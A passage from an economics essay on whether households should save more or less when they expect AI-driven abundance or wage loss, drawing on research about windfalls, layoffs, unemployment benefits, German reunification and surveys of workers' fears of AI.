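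After mineral discoveries, the current account fell immediately in financially open countries and was delayed only in countries with little foreign borrowing and lending. L'Huillier and colleagues conclude that borrowing constraints explain the delay. In their model, a country can borrow only against equipment it has already built, so it has to save for the first few years before it can borrow. However, investment rose early in the open countries too, so at least part of the money they borrowed probably went into mines, and the immediate fall in their current accounts doesn't show that households spent more.

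Another possibility is that people didn't know when the money would come. Nobody had recorded how long people expected each project to take, so L'Huillier and colleagues measured how long it actually took. Some projects took far longer than anyone could have planned for. The Natuna gas field in Indonesia, discovered in 1973, looked very promising, but its gas contained so much carbon dioxide that development was still stalled in 2016. An Indonesian who had spent more in 1973 because of Natuna would still have been waiting for the income more than forty years later.

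News of an oil discovery is also narrower than news of transformative AI. Arezki and colleagues doubt that news of a technology that raises productivity throughout the economy ever arrives all at once. They suspect that firms in a few sectors see its potential first and that everyone else recognises it slowly. In their model, the best response also depends on the kind of news. When they changed the model so that the growing sector used as much labour as the rest of the economy, consumption rose slowly after the news and spiked when productivity improved. This happens partly because people in the model want to spend more when they work more, and a labour-intensive boom gives them more work. AI that replaces workers would not give them more work, so the oil version, in which consumption jumps immediately, may be the better guide.

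### Why people wait for the money

Some households wait for a windfall to arrive before spending more because they can't borrow against it. Borrowing constraints fit the 2001 rebates, the Singapore results and the mineral discoveries, but they can't explain why Alaskans with plenty of cash wait until October, when their dividend arrives. A government can pledge an oil field to its lenders, which may be why Arezki and colleagues found similar responses to oil in financially open and closed countries. Nobody can borrow against expected AI riches, but people don't need a loan to stop saving, so borrowing constraints can't explain why anyone who expects abundance keeps saving.

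Kueng's explanation for the Alaskans is that they lose very little by waiting. Suppose a household spends the whole dividend when it arrives instead of spreading it over the year. Kueng shows that the cost of this mistake grows with the square of the dividend's share of annual spending:

loss ∝ (dividend / annual spending)²

Mishandling a dividend worth 20% of a household's spending therefore does a hundred times as much harm as mishandling one worth 2%. Kueng sorted households that weren't short of cash by how much they stood to lose. Those with the least to lose spent 85% of the dividend soon after it arrived, compared with 15% for those with the most to lose. The rich also spent more of it, because the same payment matters less to a larger budget. Because households with more at stake were more careful, most of them lost less than a day's worth of spending per year. Earlier researchers,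 including Nicholas Souleles in a 1999 study of American tax refunds, had looked for an effect of payment size, but Kueng says their data were too limited to settle the matter.

This excuse doesn't work for someone who is sure that AI will make everyone rich. If the person in the running example is certain to receive 1,000 later but still saves 30.3, they spend about 70 now instead of 100. In return they can spend about 1,150 later instead of 1,000, which hardly improves their life.

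Ignoring AI when deciding how much to save works well for someone who thinks riches are unlikely. Suppose they give shared abundance a 10% chance and ordinary growth a 90% chance. The best amount to save is 28.7, only slightly less than the 30.3 that suits ordinary growth alone. Ignoring AI and saving 30.3 lowers their wellbeing by as much as losing less than a dollar of spending for every $1,000 they earn. If they think the two outcomes are equally likely, the best amount is about 20, and the equivalent loss from ignoring AI is about $33 per $1,000. So people who half believe the forecasts but have changed nothing may be making a real mistake.

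Inattention is a weaker explanation for the Alaskan results. Newspapers report on the dividend all year, and Kueng points out that people who review their budgets only occasionally should still react only to what they have learned since their last review. By October they have learned very little that is new, yet Alaskans respond to the whole payment. Inattention could matter more with AI, because there is no official amount to read about and no annual date to prompt people to review their budgets. A saver could follow AI news closely without ever connecting it to their pension contributions.

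Some affluent households may have weaker reasons to save. *Intertemporal Self-Insurance and Excess Sensitivity of Affluent Households*, a 2026 working paper from Sweden's central bank, models households that differ in how much they want to protect themselves against bad years, regardless of how much cash they hold now. Those who want less protection spend more of each payment. This could explain why some rich Alaskans spend their dividends quickly, but it can't easily explain why they wait for them, because people with money in the bank and little interest in saving have no reason to hold back in September, before the dividend arrives.

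Distrust explains at most a little of why Alaskans didn't spend the dividend before it arrived. The state has paid it since 1982, and the forecasts become more accurate as October approaches. If people were waiting until they felt sure of the money, their spending should rise over those months, but Kueng found that it didn't. The American and Singaporean governments had also committed to their payments before making them, so these studies show little about how people treat a promise they have good reason to doubt.

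People who expect shared abundance have much better reasons to wait than the Alaskans did. No law entitles them to the money, and, as with Natuna, nobody can tell them when it will come. Because the payment may never arrive, waiting is sensible for them, though it is partly a mistake when a payment is certain. A household's unchanged saving rate is also poor evidence of what it believes about AI, since most Alaskans did not spend early even when they knew the amount and the month.

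## If you expect your wages to fall

Many people who worry about AI expect machines to do their work for less, leaving them to live on whatever they own by then. If they are right, they should save more now, even if AI makes the economy much richer.

### Future earnings as an asset

Economists treat a worker's future pay as an asset, which they call human capital or human wealth. In Friedman's theory, as the economist Neng Wang restates it, a person's total wealth is their savings plus the value today of the income they expect to earn. Each year, they can spend what that total would pay out.

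Take a 37-year-old who has $100,000 in savings, earns $60,000 a year and plans to work for thirty more years. If we discount future pay at 2% a year, their human wealth is about $1.34 million, thirteen times their savings. If they learned that AI would end their pay in ten years, their human wealth would drop to about $540,000. They would be about $800,000 poorer, although their salary and bank balance would be unchanged.

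The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, points out that the usual risk questionnaires don't cover the value or riskiness of a client's future income. *Life Cycle Portfolio Choice with Human Capital and Social Security* (Scott, Shoven and colleagues, 2026) explains that many retirement funds are designed on the assumption that future earnings are "bond-like", meaning steady and fairly safe. Someone who expects AI to displace them thinks their earnings may fall or stop.

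Wages can fall even as the economy grows. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. If AI doubles output to 200 but cuts the workers' share to 10%, workers receive 20, a third of what they had, while owners receive 180. A worker who expects this has the same reason to save as one who expects a deep depression, except that savings may earn much more.

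### Losing a job and losing the value of your work

Friedman's theory also implies a rule for how much to save before a fall in pay. Campbell (1986), in *Does Saving Anticipate Declining Labor Income?*, shows that saving should equal the value today of all the falls in pay that a household expects:

saving = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + F₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here r is the yearly real interest rate, F₁ is how much the household expects its yearly pay to fall next year, F₂ is the further fall the year after, and so on. A rise in pay counts as a negative fall. Campbell found that American saving between 1953 and 1984 helped predict falls in labour income.

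Under this rule, a permanent loss of pay requires far more saving than a temporary one. Suppose a worker expects to lose $30,000 of pay ten years from now, for one year only. At 2% interest, they should save about $480 a year. If they expect their pay to drop by $30,000 in ten years and never recover, they should save about $24,600 a year. These amounts assume a household that lasts forever. A person with a limited life would need to save less for the permanent loss, but still far more than for the temporary one.

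Most layoffs fall between these two cases, because people usually find new work but at lower pay. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) reports how much American workers earned after losing a job and finding another. Older workers typically earned only 74% of their former pay. The paper also estimates how many years of work people have left, assuming they retire at 67 and discounting later years at 4%. Combining the two gives a rough cost of job loss, measured in years of former pay:

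| | New pay as a share of old pay | Cost if the pay cut lasts until 67 | Cost if all pay stops for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 95% | 1.0 years of pay | 19.7 years of pay |
| Prime-age workers | 92% | 1.2 years of pay | 14.7 years of pay |
| Older workers | 74% | 1.5 years of pay | 5.9 years of pay |

The figures in the middle column are too low because they leave out time spent looking for work and people who never found any. Even so, an ordinary layoff costs older workers the most, while the end of paid work would cost young workers the most because they have earned so little of their lifetime pay. An emergency fund of several months' expenses can carry someone of any age through a typical layoff, but it would hardly help a 25-year-old whose work had permanently lost its value.

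### Displacement in the running example

In the ordinary-growth case, the person in the running example has outside income of 40 later and saves 30.3. Suppose they are certain that displacement will cut this to 10. If savings still grow by a factor of 1.5, the formula gives:

s = (100 × √1.5 − 10) / (1.5 + √1.5) = 112.5 / 2.725 ≈ 41.3

They spend 58.7 now and 71.9 later. If they ignored the forecast and kept saving 30.3, they would have only 55.4 to spend later. That mistake would lower their wellbeing as much as losing about $48 of every $1,000 they earn now.

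Now suppose they think displacement is as likely as not, so that outside income will be either 10 or 40, an average of 25. If they were certain to get 25, they would save 35.8. Because they might get only 10, they save 37.3. So they save 5.5 more than in ordinary growth because they expect less income on average, and another 1.5 as a precaution. Wang's *Caballero Meets Bewley* distinguishes the same two motives and adds impatience as a reason to save less.

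A person with a 10% chance of displacement saves 32.2, only 1.9 more than in ordinary growth, but over 40% of the increase is precautionary. A person who is certain of displacement does no precautionary saving, because they know what they will need.

Current labour statistics give little reason to be certain that your wages will fall. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new American unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, and that wages were growing by about 3.5% a year. But economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

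The lack of clear job losses from AI so far is weaker evidence that jobs are safe than it seems. Surveys suggest that generative AI saves American workers only 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, according to Meng and Chen (2026) in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Even if employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts, the effect would be small. Meng and Chen re-estimated two employment comparisons that had found no clear effect of AI, and neither could rule out an effect of that size. So the data don't show that jobs will be safe once people use AI for much more of their work.

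### High returns can replace extra saving

Displacement could also make savings grow faster, because the owners of capital would receive much of what workers used to earn. If each saved dollar grows to 5 dollars, or about 8.4% a year for twenty years, the person who is certain of displacement saves 29.5. That is slightly less than in ordinary growth:

| | Outside income | Return factor | Saving | Spending now | Spending later |
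|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 40 | 1.5 | 30.3 | 69.7 | 85.4 |
| Displacement, ordinary return | 10 | 1.5 | 41.3 | 58.7 | 71.9 |
| Displacement, high return | 10 | 5 | 29.5 | 70.5 | 157.6 |

The displaced person is better off both now and later than they would have been in ordinary growth if they get the high return, but worse off in both periods if they get the ordinary return. At the ordinary return, they would have to save 98 of the 100 they earn to spend 157.6 later.

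Access to the high return therefore matters at least as much as the saving rate. If company profits soar, someone who keeps all their savings in a bank account may get only the ordinary return while investors get the high one. Saving less because you expect a high return is also risky. If the person saves 29.5 and the return turns out to be ordinary, they will have only 54 to spend later.

With logarithmic utility, however, the displaced person saves slightly more at the high return (49) than at the ordinary one (46.7).

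*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* adds another motive for saving. In its model, if richer households gain control of more AI labour, households save partly to keep up with each other.

So far, the gains from AI have gone largely to people who already own shares. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI boom was raising the value of the funds many retirees live on, and that the ten largest mutual funds in American workplace pensions held an average of 38% of their assets in technology and communications companies. It also cited a Stanford study that found a 13% fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Young workers have the most future pay to lose, and few have had much time to buy shares.

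### How long savings can last

The running example has only two periods, so it can't show how long a person could live on savings while their wages shrink. *How to Die Optimally* (ngrislain, 2026), a blog post, describes a model that can. The blogger and two economist friends worked out the problem on paper, then had AI models, mainly Claude and GPT, do most of the remaining work.

In the model, AI lowers a person's wage at a steady rate, and the person must spend a minimum amount to survive. They can save and invest while their wage is still high, and they "die" economically when they can no longer afford the minimum. They have logarithmic utility and choose how much to spend at each moment, which also determines how long their money lasts.

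Let w be the wage today, d the yearly rate at which it decays, m the minimum spending per year and r the interest rate. If the person starts with no savings, then:

value today of all future wages = w / (r + d)

cost today of minimum spending forever = m / r

The person can last forever if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives the fastest decay they can withstand:

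d ≤ r × (w/m − 1)

ngrislain calls the boundary between lasting forever and running out the "immortality frontier". With a wage of 100, a minimum of 30 and interest of 5%, the person can withstand a decay rate of up to 11.7% a year. At 10%, their future wages are worth 100/0.15 ≈ 667, which is more than the 600 that minimum spending costs. At 20%, their wages are worth only 400, so they will run out eventually.

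When that happens depends on how much they spend. At 20% decay, the results are:

| Yearly spending | Years until they can't afford the minimum |
|---|---|
| Whatever they earn | 6 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 40 | 13 |
| 30 | 22 |

Someone who spends each wage as it comes can't afford the minimum after six years. Someone who lives on 30 from the start has saved about 210 by then, enough for seven years of minimum spending. Interest and their remaining wages extend that to almost sixteen years. Spending 40 instead of 30 makes the money run out about nine years sooner. The frugal plan lasts longest, but it isn't necessarily best, because the person also cares about living comfortably.

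Saving early matters because the person earns most of their remaining pay in the first few years. If they spend everything they earn for three years and then cut their spending to 30, their money lasts about ten years in total instead of 22.

The interest rate also has a large effect on how long savings last. At 20% decay, the person would never run out if their savings earned at least 8.6% a year. At 2% interest, even someone whose wage decays at only 10% would run out of savings after about 40 years.

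### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out public support payments, and even a modest one would change its results. At 20% decay, the person's future wages fall 200 short of what they need to support themselves forever. A payment of 10 a year, worth 200 today at 5% interest, would close that gap. Many people can expect some public support in old age. Scott and colleagues note that American Social Security replaces a larger share of income for low earners than for high earners. But it doesn't start until people are in their sixties, so someone who loses their wages at 45 would wait many years for it.

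The model also assumes that people never find new work. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects AI to lower pay for many of the workers it affects, but also to create many new opportunities, and doesn't expect lasting mass unemployment. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas tries to identify future jobs by asking what will stay scarce when machines can make almost everything. Imas writes that before factories, customers knew the weaver or baker personally, and that this was part of what they were buying. If people still want to buy from other people, some jobs could survive even though machines can do them. These jobs could make a large difference even if they didn't pay well. If the person could always earn 20 a year, a fifth of their old wage, their money could last forever even at 20% decay.

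The model also holds prices fixed. If the cost of the minimum fell by 2.5% a year, the person with 20% decay would never run out of money. If it rose by 1% a year, perhaps because of rent, even the person with 10% decay would eventually run out.

Assuming that wages will fall steadily is also optimistic in one respect, because people would see the decline in each paycheck. Real job losses tend to be more sudden. Lichtenberg writes that the share of Americans in routine jobs dropped in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Someone with a stable salary could lose all of it in the next recession without any earlier decline.

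With these changes, the savings could last 10 years or forever instead of 22 years, so the model is a poor guide to how long anyone's money will last. The conclusion that people should save while their pay is still high is more reliable, because it holds in all of these versions unless support or new work replaces most of the lost wage.

### Who can't save more

A person needs spare income to follow this advice. In the same model, a low-paid worker who earns 35 and needs 30 to live on can withstand a wage decay rate of only 0.8% a year, compared with 11.7% for someone who earns 100. If the low-paid worker's wage decays at 10% a year, it no longer covers their needs after a year and a half. If they save every spare dollar from the start, they can cover their needs for just over three years.

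Many people with low pay have very little saved. The Federal Reserve's *Report on the Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households* shows that in 2025 only 21% of American adults without a high school degree had three months of emergency savings, compared with 42% of those whose highest qualification was a high school degree. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models how automation affects households with different amounts of capital. In the model, households with little capital live mainly on wages and government transfers, so high returns on capital do almost nothing for them, and they can't borrow to buy more.

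Other workers earn enough to save but may not have enough time. Someone who loses their income next year can't build a fund that takes ten years, and would do better to keep their savings in cash than to lock them away. People without access to a workplace pension or a low-fee investment account may have the time and money to save, but earn much less on their savings than other investors do.

Workers in exposed jobs are often well prepared, at least for an ordinary job change. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, studied the 37.1 million Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers have an above-average ability to adapt, while 6.1 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. According to Papanikolaou's (2025) comment on the research, the measure of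 adaptability combines liquid wealth, age, local population density, and how well a worker's skills transfer to other jobs. Living in a city and having transferable skills help people find another job, but they help much less if AI lowers wages in nearly every job, in which case liquid wealth matters most.

A wage collapse could also make it harder for the next generation to save. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes a model in which automation enriches people who already own capital, but wages fall so far that later generations save less and the capital stock shrinks. Imas thinks this is unlikely to shrink the whole economy. But even in a growing economy, people who start work after wages have collapsed would never have a high wage to save from.

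These people depend more on outside income than on their own saving. A public payment of 10 a year would let the worker who earns 35 last almost fifteen years instead of three.

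## How workers behave when they expect to lose their jobs

Workers who expect to lose their pay should save more while they still have it. Economists have used surveys, tax records and bank accounts to study whether people do this before ordinary layoffs. Some people who see a layoff coming do save for it, but very little, and many do nothing even when they know which month their income will fall. There is much less evidence about AI, but in a recent American survey, workers who feared losing their jobs to it were more likely than others to expect to save less.

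### Whether people see a layoff coming

The Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of people over 50 and their spouses, asks workers for the percent chance of losing their job in the next 12 months. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, compared 26,640 of these answers with what happened next. The average answer was 15.7%, but only 3.1% of the workers involuntarily lost their jobs within the year.

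Taken literally, workers' answers overstated the risk fivefold. Some workers may have been too pessimistic, but people also answer such questions imprecisely, and when the true chance is close to zero, most errors make the answer too high. The answers still helped predict who would lose their job. Workers who said 0% lost their jobs 1.9% of the time, and the risk rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the answer, so someone who said 50% had roughly a 6% chance of losing their job. The pattern held when Hendren compared workers with similar pay, occupations and years in the job, so workers knew something about their prospects that couldn't be inferred from these facts.

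Hendren tested whether people act on this knowledge using another long-running survey, which records what American families spend on food. In the year before they became unemployed, people cut their food spending by 2.7% compared with people who kept their jobs. They were still working and their income had not fallen, so they seem to have been preparing. When they became unemployed, their food spending fell by another 7% to 8%.

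A cut of 2.7% is small, but most of these people didn't yet know they would lose their jobs. Hendren estimates that workers get only about 10% of the news about their unemployment in the year of this cut, and 80% in the following year. If people respond in proportion to the news, a worker who went from no risk to certain unemployment would cut food spending by about 27%.

Families also prepare by earning more. When a worker put the chance of losing their job above 50%, their spouse was 2 percentage points more likely to have started working than when the worker put it at 0%. That is a large difference, because only 3.9% of spouses started work between one survey and the next. Hendren found the same response in families where the worker kept their job, so spouses were reacting to the risk itself. But a second income is less reliable if AI threatens both partners' jobs. Even in this survey,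 workers who feared for their jobs were more likely to have a spouse who became unemployed within the next year.

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, confirmed that workers' expectations predict job loss. If workers who expect a layoff cut back and save beforehand, their spending should fall less afterward than that of workers who didn't expect one. Stephens found little evidence of this.

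Both results could be right. Cutting food spending by 2.7% for a year doesn't save enough to prevent a much larger cut later. The survey answers are also so imprecise that comparing people who expected a layoff with those who didn't will put many of them in the wrong group, which makes a real difference harder to find.

### How much Norwegians saved beforehand

Norway's tax records show each household's financial wealth at the end of every year, so economists can measure saving directly. In *Saving and Portfolio Allocation Before and After Job Loss*, Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2016) used these records to follow households for nine years around a job loss. In their 2012 draft, the sample was 5,513 couples in which the man became unemployed between 1999 and 2003, after at least four years without unemployment.

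In the three years before the job loss, the average couple built up about $1,000 of extra financial wealth. They also moved money out of shares and into bank deposits and bonds, although the typical couple owned no shares to begin with. In the years after the job loss, their after-tax pay fell short by about $12,500 in total, and they drew $3,000 from their savings. The extra $1,000 therefore covered about 8% of the lost pay. These couples earned around $80,000 a year before tax, so they had saved an extra 0.4% of their earnings each year.

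Some of them might have been saving because they planned to leave their jobs. To check, Basten and colleagues looked separately at 1,075 men who lost their jobs when their workplace shrank by at least half, which no single worker could have planned. These men's households followed a similar pattern, though the group was too small for precise estimates. Among couples who never became unemployed, wealth did not rise and fall this way around a randomly chosen year.

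The $1,000 is an average over couples who expected the job loss and couples who didn't, so those who expected it probably saved more. Norwegians also had less reason to save than most workers. Unemployment benefits typically replaced about 62% of their previous pay and lasted at least two years, and most of the men were soon back at work. In theory, people should save very little before a temporary loss like this, so the small amount isn't evidence that Norwegians were careless. But we also can't infer from it how much they would have saved if they had expected to lose their pay permanently.

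### When people know the date

Uncertainty can't explain a failure to prepare when people know exactly when their income will fall. In most American states, unemployment benefits stop after six months. *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 households that received benefits between 2014 and 2016. Its main results cover states where the limit was six months.

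Households cut their spending on nondurable goods and services by 6% when they became unemployed, and then by less than 1% a month while they received unemployment benefits. In the month after benefits ran out, they cut it by 12%, more than in all the previous months combined. They spent less on groceries, drugstore purchases and their share of medical bills, and their spending stayed low for at least the next five months. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months, the sharp drop came after four months.

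These people could have spent a little less in the earlier months and kept the money for later. Borrowing constraints can't explain why they didn't, because saving doesn't require a loan. Hope of finding work doesn't explain the drop either, because only 26% of those still unemployed in the last month of benefits found a job that month. In Ganong and Noel's model of people who look ahead, search for work and can't borrow, spending declined gradually, without a sharp drop when benefits ended. The model matched the bank records only when about a third of the people still unemployed when benefits ended cared far more about the present than about the future.

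Brazilian workers raised their spending by about 35% when they were laid off. They received a lump sum worth 4.7 months' pay on average, followed by up to five monthly benefit payments. Once all the payments had stopped, they were spending 14% less than before the layoff. These figures come from Gerard and Naritomi's *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, which followed about 400,000 workers in the state of São Paulo through shop receipts that customers could link to their tax numbers in return for rewards.

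The lump sum would have let them spread that loss over many months. Instead, they kept their spending steady until the last benefit payment and then cut it by 8% to 13%. Workers fired for misconduct, who receive no payments, cut their spending immediately, so the money made the others spend more.

The receipts leave out rent and most services, and Gerard and Naritomi couldn't observe the lump sums, so they calculated each one from the legal rules. These gaps probably don't explain the result, because spending on food rose too, and the increase was similar whether people found a new job immediately or were still out of work a year later.

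Both pairs of economists explain their findings by present bias, a tendency to give today extra weight over every later date. They represent it by multiplying all future wellbeing by a number β (beta) below one. Gerard and Naritomi's best estimate of β is 0.70 if workers know they have this bias, and 0.44 if they don't. Many workers do seem to know, since most of the benefit applicants Gerard and Naritomi interviewed would not want all their benefits at once, even though a lump sum would leave them better off financially. Most of those who didn't want it said they needed help to control their spending.

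In the running example, β multiplies the right-hand side of the Euler equation. If savings grow by a factor of 1.5, the person saves:

| | No present bias | β = 0.70 | β = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth (outside income 40) | 30.3 | 24.7 | 17.8 |
| Certain displacement (outside income 10) | 41.3 | 36.6 | 30.8 |
| Extra saving because of displacement | 11.0 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

Present bias makes people save too little, but they still respond to bad news. Even the most biased person in the table saves much more when they expect displacement, though only as much as an unbiased person who expects ordinary growth.

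The example has only one date to save, so it can't show people putting it off. In real life, someone with a strong present bias can plan to start saving next month, and when next month comes, plan to start the month after. This is a particular danger for someone who expects AI to take their job in five or ten years, because each month's delay seems to make almost no difference. The Americans in Ganong and Noel's study had only six months to plan for, and many still didn't prepare.

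### A shock to a whole economy

For people who expect AI to change the whole labour market, East Germans after reunification in 1990 are a better comparison than workers in an ordinary layoff. East Germans' jobs, pay and pensions all became part of a different economic system, while someone laid off in ordinary times can usually look for another job in an economy that hasn't changed much.

In *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification*, Fuchs-Schündeln (2008) found that East Germans saved a larger share of their income than West Germans did. The difference was largest among people who were older at reunification, and it shrank over time in every age group. A life-cycle model could reproduce these three patterns only if it included precautionary saving.

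The age pattern makes sense if people were trying to build up wealth they had not needed under their old system. A 50-year-old had perhaps fifteen years before retiring, while a 25-year-old had forty and could save more slowly. If so, the age difference would shrink as people approached the amount they wanted.

East Germans also gained from reunification in some ways, so bad news was only part of the reason they saved more. Still, their saving shows that a large group of people can save more for years when their economic future becomes uncertain. The Norwegian and American studies cover shorter and milder losses, so they provide no evidence of this.

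A problem in most research on job risk is that cautious people tend both to choose safe jobs and to save a lot. If a cautious civil servant has large savings and a carefree salesman has none, risky jobs can appear to make people save less. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection*, avoided this problem by studying East Germans who had chosen their occupations before reunification, when nobody knew how risky those occupations would be in a market economy. They concluded that researchers who ignore how people choose their jobs may seriously underestimate precautionary saving.

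AI could offer a similar test. Someone who became a translator in 2010 probably didn't expect language models to threaten the job, so cautious people had no special reason to avoid it. If translators now started saving more than similar workers in less exposed jobs, that would be good evidence that AI was the reason.

### How many workers expect AI to take their jobs

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Only people who used AI at work answered this question until the last round, so the average for all workers depends heavily on the answers from March 2026.

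Most workers thought they were less likely to lose their jobs than the average suggests. Among those who didn't use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, but high answers from others raised the group's average to 18%. Among those who did use it, the average was 25%, and one in ten put the chance above 50%.

Workers who used AI more were also more afraid of it. Every ten extra hours of use a week went with a 3.2-point higher perceived risk, even among workers in the same broad occupation. Workers with above-average fears were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while less fearful workers were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they see AI do the main tasks of their job. People who already feel threatened may also spend more time learning to use AI.

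The same researchers looked for signs that these fears were coming true. They compared 85 groups of occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using a measure of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. In occupations where this measure predicted 10 percentage points more AI use, employers posted 2.7% fewer jobs, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

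Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears far exceed the job losses so far. Their estimates rule out mass displacement by 2025, but not smaller effects. Job postings could have fallen by up to 8%, and the monthly rate of job loss, normally about 1.1%, could have risen by up to 0.37 percentage points, or about a third.

One version of the test did find a large effect. Postings fell by a statistically significant 11% when the researchers used a measure from Anthropic based largely on how people actually use AI. They trust this version less because firms already in trouble may push their staff to use AI, so weak demand could cause heavy AI use instead of the reverse. That objection is reasonable, but the 11% could still be right. The data on postings also end in February 2025, while some of the workers' forecasts run to March 2028.

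The 20% figure is not a reliable estimate of the true risk. If workers overstate this risk as much as the older workers in Hendren's study did, the true chance would be about 4%. AI might justify more pessimism than was reasonable in an ordinary year, but nobody has yet been able to compare these forecasts with two years of results.

Even if 20% were right, it would justify only a moderate increase in saving. If the person in the running example sees a 20% chance of displacement that would cut their later outside income from 40 to 10, their best saving rises from 30.3 to 33.7. A 20% chance of an ordinary job loss would justify a smaller increase, because most people who lose a job find another one. Researchers could easily miss such a small change if they only asked people whether they will save more or less.

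### What worried workers expect to save

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI and saving to the New York Fed's monthly survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. According to the Boston Fed's summary, *Worker survey*, the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. Sixty percent expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry.

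*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses the survey to study saving. The share of workers who agreed that they would save a smaller part of their pay in the coming year than in the current one rose from 11% in 2024 to 21% in 2025.

Workers who were worried about AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree than workers who weren't, which is the opposite of what precautionary saving predicts. This estimate controls for income, age and many other characteristics, including whether the person had recently saved less than the year before.

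The result was much stronger in some groups than in others:

| Workers | Compared with | Extra chance of expecting to save a lower share |
|---|---|---|
| Not worried about AI, 2025 | Not worried, 2024 | 10 points |
| Worried about AI, either year | Not worried, 2024 | About 15 points |
| Worried and over 45 | Younger and not worried | 21 points |
| Not worried, but could afford less than a year earlier (2025) | Neither problem | 13 points |
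| Worried and could afford less (2025) | Neither problem | Nearly 26 points |

Fear of AI explains almost none of the rise from 11% to 21% in the share of workers who expected lower saving. The share worried about AI grew by about 5 percentage points from 2024 to 2025. If each of these additional workers became 8 points more likely to expect lower saving, the overall share expecting it would rise by only 0.4 points. Most of the increase must have come from something that also affected workers who weren't worried about AI.

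Prices are the most likely cause. In 2025, 41% of workers said they could not have afforded the same goods and services they had bought the year before. Of these workers, 35% expected to save a lower share of their earnings, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that workers who fear AI may also have been in financial difficulty already, or expected to be soon, which would leave them less able to save. When the researchers accounted for affordability, the effect of AI fears became somewhat smaller and less certain but did not disappear.

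The survey is limited as evidence about saving because it records what people expected to do, and nobody has checked what they did. If about 10% of workers were worried in 2025, the survey included at most about 130 of them that year and about half as many in 2024. Comparisons between smaller groups, such as older and younger worried workers, so rest on very few people.

The survey's saving rate is the share of income that people plan to save rather than invest or spend. A worker who stopped adding to a bank account and put the same money into an index fund would therefore count as saving less, although economists would say their saving had not changed. People who are excited about AI shares and afraid for their jobs might do this.

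The published results also count only the workers who expected to save less. If fear led some people to save much more and others slightly less, the results would include only the second group.

### Whether the AI results contradict the older ones

The survey question covers the year ahead, and some of the worried workers may have expected to lose their jobs in that time. If so, they were right to expect to save less, because people who prepare for a layoff save before it and spend their savings after it. The Norwegian couples' wealth, for example, fell once the man became unemployed. Someone who had already started saving more in 2025 because of AI might also expect to save a smaller share in 2026. Chapleau and colleagues asked about earlier changes in saving, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

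Worry about AI can also raise a worker's saving while higher living costs lower it by more. Suppose the person in the running example has to pay 10 more this year for the same rent and groceries. Their best saving falls from 30.3 to 25.8. If they also come to expect a 10% chance of displacement, it rises only to 27.8. In the Boston Fed survey, this person would report being worried about AI and expecting to save a lower share of their earnings, even though the worry had raised their saving by 2.

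This explanation works only if worried workers have tighter budgets than others. The survey gives it some support, because workers with higher incomes were less likely to expect their saving to fall. But the result was strongest among men and among workers over 45, who usually don't have the least money to spare. Older workers might expect to save less for other reasons, such as retiring early if they lose their jobs. The groups are too small to settle the question.

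Worried workers may also be pessimistic about other things that affect saving. In *Correlated Beliefs and Lifecycle Behavior*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American adults on their expectations about ten subjects, including jobs, pay, prices, investment returns and how long they would live. They classed 37% as general pessimists, who expected bad outcomes in nearly every area. People who feared losing their jobs were also more likely to expect poor pay and an early death. Fear of job loss is a reason to save more, but expecting a shorter life is a reason to save less. In their model, connections like these weaken the link between any single belief and what people do with their money.

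The Boston Fed's AI survey doesn't overturn the older findings. Workers who have spare income and expect to lose their jobs seem to save a little more, and East Germans' behaviour shows that a lasting shock can produce a lasting response. The survey's result is more likely to reflect which workers are worried and how much money they have left at the end of the month than a general tendency to save less out of fear. This is a judgement, because the survey can't separate the effect of fear from other differences between worried and unworried workers.

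An experiment could test whether beliefs about AI affect saving by changing those beliefs and then measuring how much people save. In a Bank for International Settlements paper, *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this. In 2024 they randomly assigned full-time workers in the United States and Japan to be told that AI could replace either 14% or 47% of current jobs, so any later difference between the two groups should come from the information.

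The information changed people's beliefs, but not by much. 46% of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese did not change their forecasts for the next ten years. Americans who came to expect more job replacement also expected weaker short-term demand for their own work, but they were no more willing to use AI. Japanese workers were more willing to use it.

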